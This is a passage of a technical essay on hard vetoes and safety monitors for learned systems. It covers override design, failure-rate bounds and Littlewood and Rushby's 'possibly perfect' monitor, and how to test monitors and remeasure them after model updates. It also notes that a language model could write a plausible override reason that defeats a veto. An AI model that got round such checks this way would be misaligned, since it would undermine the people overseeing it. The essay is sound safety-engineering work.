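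This matters even more with a learned system. If a supervisor lifts the block because the model is 99% confident or has written a persuasive explanation, the model's output has still overruled the veto. The supervisor should have to check something the model didn't supply, such as the aisle or the patient's account. The model also shouldn't be able to fill in the reason for an override, because a language model that completes order forms could easily enter a plausible one.

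Operators make less reliable override decisions under pressure. An operator who is used to false halts will expect the next one to be false too, and their manager will notice a late delivery sooner than a small increase in risk. An absolute stop protects the operator from that pressure because nobody can blame them for refusing to lift it, but it is a poor substitute for reducing the number of false halts.

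The last consideration is whether the harm from the action, or from blocking it, can be undone. A massive overdose can kill a newborn, while reprogramming a pump after a block usually takes little time. But withholding an antibiotic from a critically ill patient can also do permanent harm, so a block on the antibiotic needs an override that works within minutes, day or night.

| Blocked action | Time to check | What a person may know | Suggested override |
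|---|---|---|---|
| Two drugs that interact | Minutes to hours | Why this patient needs both | A reason or a second person, with a fast emergency route |
| An infusion far above the maximum dose | Usually minutes | Rarely anything that would justify it | None for the infusion, and a guarded exit from the drug library |
| A manoeuvre against TCAS | Seconds | The pilot may see terrain or have a damaged aircraft | Only the pilot, and only to avoid a greater danger |
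| A robot moving towards an obstacle | Under a second | Nothing they could use in time | None |
| Restarting a stopped robot | Minutes | Whether the obstacle is real | A person who has looked at the aisle |

### Safeguards for an override

A second person provides a useful check only if they have the time and authority to refuse. In Shanghai, a pharmacist who was online could review a doctor's reason for keeping a prescription after a warning, but if the pharmacist didn't respond within 30 seconds, the system issued the prescription. That happened in roughly one in five reviews. Doctors could also reject a pharmacist's refusal by writing down a reason. They did so 60 times, and 58 of those prescriptions went out. If the hazard is severe, the block should stay in place when nobody answers. The hospital then needs enough staff to answer quickly, or it will cause delays like those in Philadelphia.

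An override should also expire, cover only one order or movement, and leave other checks active. Suppose a reflection makes the warehouse robot's sensor report an obstacle 0.25 m ahead. A supervisor who has checked the aisle could let the robot creep forward at 0.3 m/s for 10 seconds before the veto applies again. At that speed the robot can stop within about 0.10 m, not counting the safety margin, so a wrong decision would do less damage.

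Aviation limits TCAS's precedence in a similar way. IATA, the airlines' trade association, advises pilots to notify the controller immediately when they deviate from an instruction, and to return to their assigned height once TCAS signals that the conflict is over.

A committee can use a log to find rules that need correcting. All eight studies of hospital alert management in AHRQ's review described a committee that oversaw the alerts, and four used data on how often alerts fired and how often staff overrode them. There were too few studies to show which approach works best. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes, for example, an alert meant for doctors admitting a patient to hospital that also fired when an outpatient clinician opened the record. If staff override a rule often and for good reasons, the committee should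 narrow the rule instead of asking staff to pay more attention.

The committee also has to look at rules that rarely fire. In Shanghai, a rule on a nasal spray treated "2" as the total number of sprays, but in the prescribing software it meant two per nostril, so children aged 3 to 11 could get double the recommended dose without an alert. The rule flagged only two to four prescriptions a month until pharmacists found and corrected the mismatch. The next month it flagged 3,022. A log of overrides wouldn't have exposed the fault, because doctors had so few alerts to override.

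## What must be shown before a veto can be trusted?

A veto that has never missed a hazard may simply have met very few. Suppose it fails on a share $p$ of demands, meaning hazards that require it to act, and that demands are independent. The probability of no failures in $n$ demands is then $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean record, at the 95% confidence level:

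$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 demands without a failure, the true failure rate could still be 1%. To support a claim of one failure in a million demands, a team needs about three million demands without a failure, or about 4.7 million with one failure. If a warehouse robot meets a real hazard every ten hours, three million demands take 30 million hours, or more than three years for 1,000 robots working day and night. A test rig that staged one hazard a minute would need almost six years. A simulator is faster, but its results depend on how realistic it is.

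Aviation often requires much lower failure rates. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain the common target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. A fleet of 100 aircraft flies about 10 million hours in its lifetime. If each aircraft has 100 possible catastrophic failures and none should occur in that time, each type of failure must occur no more than about once in a billion hours. Testing for this rate would take three billion hours without a failure, 300 times the fleet's lifetime.

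Littlewood and Rushby consider it practical to show by testing that a system fails no more than about once in 10,000 demands. Showing a lower failure rate requires another kind of argument. Testing also requires cases that occur as often as they would in real operation, and a reliable way to judge each result.

### Why two failure rates can't be multiplied

A planner and a veto that each fail on one demand in 1,000 will both fail on only one in a million if their failures are independent. But some demands are harder than others, and experiments have shown that even separately developed programs can't be assumed to fail independently.

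Suppose 1% of demands occur in fog. The planner and the veto each fail on one in ten of these, and neither ever fails in clear air. Each then fails on one demand in 1,000 overall. But both fail on one foggy demand in 100, which is one demand in 10,000 overall and 100 times the rate that multiplication gives. In general,

$$P(\text{both fail}) = p_1\,p_2 + \operatorname{Cov}(\theta_1, \theta_2)$$

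where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the average failure rates and $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the failure probabilities for each kind of demand. The covariance is positive when the same demands are hard for both. To measure it, a team would have to observe joint failures, which are the rarest events of all.

### The possibly perfect veto

Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by asking how likely it is that the simpler component has any dangerous flaw. Their work grew out of the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. One has about 100,000 lines of software, so nobody could plausibly claim that it has no faults. That claim is plausible for the other, a much simpler hard-wired system. Littlewood and Rushby call a component *possibly perfect* if it might never fail, however long it operates.

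Let $p_A$ be the probability that the complex model fails on a demand, and $p_B$ the probability that the simple veto is imperfect. The argument has four steps:

1. The system fails on a demand only if the model and the veto both fail.
2. A perfect veto never fails, so a joint failure requires an imperfect one.
3. In the worst case, an imperfect veto fails every time the model does.
4. Whether the veto has a flaw is a fixed fact about its design. It gives no information about whether the model will fail on this particular demand, so the two probabilities can be multiplied.

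The result is

$$P(\text{system fails}) \le p_A \times p_B$$

If the model fails on one demand in 1,000 and there is a 1% chance that the veto is imperfect, the system fails on at most one demand in 100,000. Hard demands don't invalidate this bound, because it already assumes that an imperfect veto misses every model failure.

The bound treats both probabilities as known, but in practice experts have to estimate them. A failure of the model in testing may make them suspect that the designers misunderstood the task, in which case the veto may be wrong too. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability $C$ for causes that affect both:

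$$P(\text{system fails}) \le C + (1-C)\,P_A P_B$$

Here $P_A$ and $P_B$ are the experts' estimates when no such cause is present. If $C$ is one in 100,000, the bound in the example doubles to one failure in 50,000 demands. If $P_A$ and $P_B$ both improved to one in 10,000, the bound would still be about one in 100,000, because common-cause failure soon becomes the limit, as it does with voting sensors.

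The weakest part of the argument is the estimate of $P_B$. A value of 1% means roughly that if 100 teams built and checked such a veto with equal care, one would leave a dangerous flaw. Littlewood and Rushby think that proofs, analysis and testing can support values between one in 100 and one in 10,000, but they admit that nobody has experience in assessing this probability, so one in 100 is the safer value to use. *Modeling the Probability of Failure on Demand*, a later paper by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, relaxes the requirement from a perfect component to a "quasi-perfect" one, whose failure rate is too small to matter in practice.

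For a monitor that watches a machine continuously, Littlewood and Rushby use rates per hour:

$$\text{missed hazards} \le M_1 + F_A P_{B1}, \qquad \text{false halts} \le M_2 + F_B P_{B2}$$

$F_A$ is the model's rate of dangerous failures, and $F_B$ is the rate at which a flawed monitor would halt falsely. $P_{B1}$ and $P_{B2}$ are the probabilities that the monitor has each kind of flaw. $M_1$ and $M_2$ cover failures in parts that the model and the monitor share.

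Suppose a warehouse planner proposes a dangerous move once in 1,000 hours, there is a 1% chance that the veto can miss hazards, and shared parts let a hazard through once in a million hours. The system then misses at most one hazard in about 91,000 hours. If the planner and the veto share a range sensor that fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours, the limit worsens to one in about 9,000 hours. Giving the veto a separate sensor would then improve safety far more than further proofs about its code.

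### A perfect monitor with a poor rule

On May 12, 1997, an American Airlines Airbus A300 went into a series of stalls. An onboard monitor checked a data link for faults by looking for implausible data, including any roll faster than 40 degrees per second. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, but the monitor registered a link failure and triggered a reset, which blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover.

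Littlewood and Rushby point out that this monitor worked as specified, but its rule was a poor indicator of the fault it was meant to detect, just as load on the landing gear was a poor indicator of touchdown at Warsaw. Because how well a rule matches the real hazard varies between situations, they argue that the rule's reliability must be measured and can't be part of the claim of perfection.

The same applies to a veto's sensors. Even if the code for the stopping-distance check is perfect, the check can miss obstacles if its range sensor detects only 99% of them. If the veto's evidence is also wrong for a share $q$ of the model's dangerous proposals, this adds $F_A\,q$ to the rate of missed hazards. For the planner that proposes one dangerous move in 1,000 hours, a $q$ of 1% adds one missed hazard in 100,000 hours. If fog raises $q$ to 50%, it adds one in 2,000 hours, and no proof about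 the code can reduce that rate.

A team therefore has to support two claims. It can prove that the code implements the rule, but it has to measure $q$, the share of dangerous proposals for which the evidence is wrong. By the $3/n$ bound, showing that $q$ is below 1% takes about 300 dangerous proposals, all with correct evidence. A team can stage that many, but the result is valid only if they resemble the situations in which the model fails.

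### Perception as the weak point

Littlewood and Rushby's argument belongs to a tradition in safety engineering in which engineers trust a critical component only if they understand its behaviour almost completely. Nobody understands a large neural network that well, so they trust learned components as little as possible and guard them with layers of simpler systems, some of them conventionally built to a high standard. This works well if a contact switch on a cage door is enough to stop a robot arm. On a road, it is harder to build a guard that can find other road users without learned perception of its own.

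The National Academies also argue that a system can meet a safety target that its learned components can't. They contrast an image classifier that is right 97% of the time with a common target of one error in a billion. The comparison is loose, because the first figure is per image and such targets are usually per hour of operation, but a gap this large would remain under any reasonable conversion. They suggest adding fault detection, or sensors such as radar and LiDAR that can work when camera-based recognition fails. They also suggest having the component report its own uncertainty, but this has the weaknesses of any confidence threshold.

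Unlike the dependability tradition, the National Academies put much of their emphasis on improving the learned components. They want the accuracy of these components verified across all the conditions in which a system operates. That goal is still distant. By their account, methods for verifying neural networks are "orders of magnitude behind" current perception models. A detector for unfamiliar objects has a further problem, because its measured accuracy will hold in use only if the unfamiliar objects in the tests are typical of those it meets later, and nobody can check that before deployment.

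*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a 2024 survey, finds that designers of traditional monitors often assume that perception is reliable. A veto based on measurements may not need learned perception. If it does, $q$ should include the perception system's failure rate, and a proof about the rest of the veto does little to show that the whole is safe.

### A test programme

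The first tests should feed the veto faulty sensor data. Engineers can freeze a reading, delay it, remove it or shift it by a fixed amount. A missing or outdated reading should count as zero clearance. The veto can detect a frozen reading because the distance to a stationary pallet should shrink as the robot approaches.

A constant shift in a sensor's readings is harder to detect. The warehouse robot needs 0.95 m of clearance, including a margin of 0.20 m. If its sensor reads 0.10 m too far, the robot will still stop in time, because the margin covers the error. If the sensor reads 0.30 m too far, the robot will brake with only 0.65 m left and hit the obstacle, even though the software applied its rule correctly. The tests should establish the largest error the margin can cover, and maintenance staff then have to keep the sensor's error within that limit.

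Many of the tests should be close to the limit, for example at clearances of 0.94 and 0.96 m. Zheng and colleagues recommend using such tests to set the thresholds at which a monitor intervenes, and formally verifying the monitor's logic. They warn that thresholds set this way are not formal guarantees. Spotorno, Fröhlich and Campos give the same warning in *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) about thresholds fitted to a statistical model of rare, extreme readings. A separate team should design the final tests and collect its own data, as the National Academies advise for learned components, because the developers may miss the same situations in the tests that they missed in the design.

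To count false halts, a team can replay recorded operation with the veto switched on but unable to stop anything. By the same bound, 3,000 representative hours without a false halt would support a claim of less than one per 1,000 hours. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, developed a version of this for a simulated car:

1. The learned controller drives without the monitor until it crashes or reaches its destination, while the simulator records every action.
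2. The team replays the drive and logs the monitor's alarms without letting it brake.
3. In the last two seconds before a recorded crash, the monitor can brake, and the team checks whether it prevents the crash.
4. Any earlier alarm counts as false.

If the monitor could brake throughout the replay, a false alarm might slow the car so much that it never met the hazard, and the team would not learn whether the monitor could handle it. But the method leaves out the harm false halts can cause, such as a rear-end crash. It may also count a correct alarm as false because it came three seconds before the crash instead of two.

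The team also has to show that the model's commands reach the veto in the software that customers receive. The emergency veto in Pal's Patronus system never received a request because a parser replaced or redirected the requests first. Engineers can trace every route from the model to the motors in the released version and show that each one passes through the veto. They can then disconnect the motors, insert a forbidden command at the model's output, and confirm that the veto blocks it. A test that inserted the command directly at the veto's input would have missed the fault in Patronus.

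The connection between the veto and the machine it controls needs the same scrutiny. On February 8, 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks feeding them had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam. A separate monitor checked for low fuel, but the aircraft's warning computer discarded its alarm unless both fuel-control computers had failed. One was still classed as healthy, even though its commands weren't reaching the pumps. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers added this condition to prevent false alarms. The monitor would have passed a test on its own, so tests have to check that the brakes engage or that the warning reaches the pilots.

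### After a model update

A better model can make a veto less effective. The *coverage* of a veto is the share of hazards that it stops, and the crash rate is

$$\text{crash rate} = \text{hazard rate} \times (1 - \text{coverage})$$

Suppose an old driving model causes 100 hazards per million kilometres and the veto stops 90% of them, leaving 10 crashes. A new model causes 40, but the hazards it avoids are mostly the easy ones that the veto used to catch. If the veto now stops only 70% of hazards, 12 crashes remain, so the car is slightly more dangerous even though the new model is much safer on its own.

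Terrosi and colleagues tested successive versions of a learned controller with the same LiDAR-based monitor. They found that further training could reduce the monitor's coverage, and could even make the controller safer but the whole car less safe. Their car was a simple simulation with a partly trained controller, so the experiment shows that this can happen, but not how often. Even so, a coverage figure measured with an old model shouldn't be reused for a new one.

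A claim that a veto is perfect holds up better under model updates than a measurement of its coverage does. A perfect veto stops every hazard it is designed for, whichever model caused it, and a safer model lowers the bound $p_A \times p_B$. But if tests show that the veto's own logic misses even one such hazard, the veto is imperfect and $p_B$ is 1. Its designers then have to rely on measured coverage and measure it again after each update. They also have to remeasure $q$, since a new model may fail in situations where the veto's sensors also do badly.

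Before each release, a team should replay its recorded hazards with the new model and look for new kinds of failure. It should also repeat the test with a forbidden command, because an update can change the format of the model's output. The team should run the same checks after changing a sensor, map or set of brakes.

### Standards and law

None of the main standards and laws requires a hard veto by name, but several affect how a company has to justify one. The current published edition of IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, is the second, from 2010. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the third edition. Voting on part 2 of that edition, which adds requirements on common-cause failures, closed on November 13, 2026, according to Genorma's *IEC 61508-2 ED3*.

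A draft of part 1 of ISO/IEC TS 22440 from BSI, the British standards body, sorts AI software into classes. Engineers can assess Class I software with existing safety methods. Class II software needs further methods, and the draft accepts it only if it also meets the specification's extra requirements. A stopping-distance check in ordinary code would avoid those requirements, but a veto that relies on a neural detector might not. The classes come from ISO/IEC TR 5469, the 2024 technical report that preceded TS 22440. That report gives non-binding guidance, and one measure it describes is a supervisor that keeps a learned component within safe limits.

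For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) treats monitors and redundancy around a learned model as possible safety measures, which the manufacturer has to justify. UL 4600 requires an autonomous product to have a safety case, a structured argument in which evidence supports every safety claim. UL 4600 doesn't prescribe an architecture, so a company that relies on a veto has to present evidence that the veto works.

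Aviation standards come closest to describing a veto. The 2021 edition of ASTM F3269 sets out how a trusted monitor and recovery function can limit the behaviour of a complex function that engineers can't fully verify. Littlewood and Rushby note that another aircraft guideline, ARP4754, similarly allows a system that needs the highest level of assurance, A, to combine a main channel at level C with a monitor at level A.

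The EU Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 20, 2027, prohibits control systems with self-evolving behaviour from making a machine act outside its defined task and movement space. A hard veto on position and speed is an obvious way to comply. If the veto itself uses machine learning with self-evolving behaviour to perform a safety function, an outside body must assess it.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including, where appropriate, a means of stopping the system safely, such as a stop button. Article 15 requires these systems to be robust and says that backup or fail-safe plans may help. A 2026 amendment postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws. The two articles don't apply directly to cars and aircraft, which have their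 own approval rules. An automatic veto could be part of a fail-safe plan under Article 15, but it wouldn't replace the human oversight that Article 14 requires.
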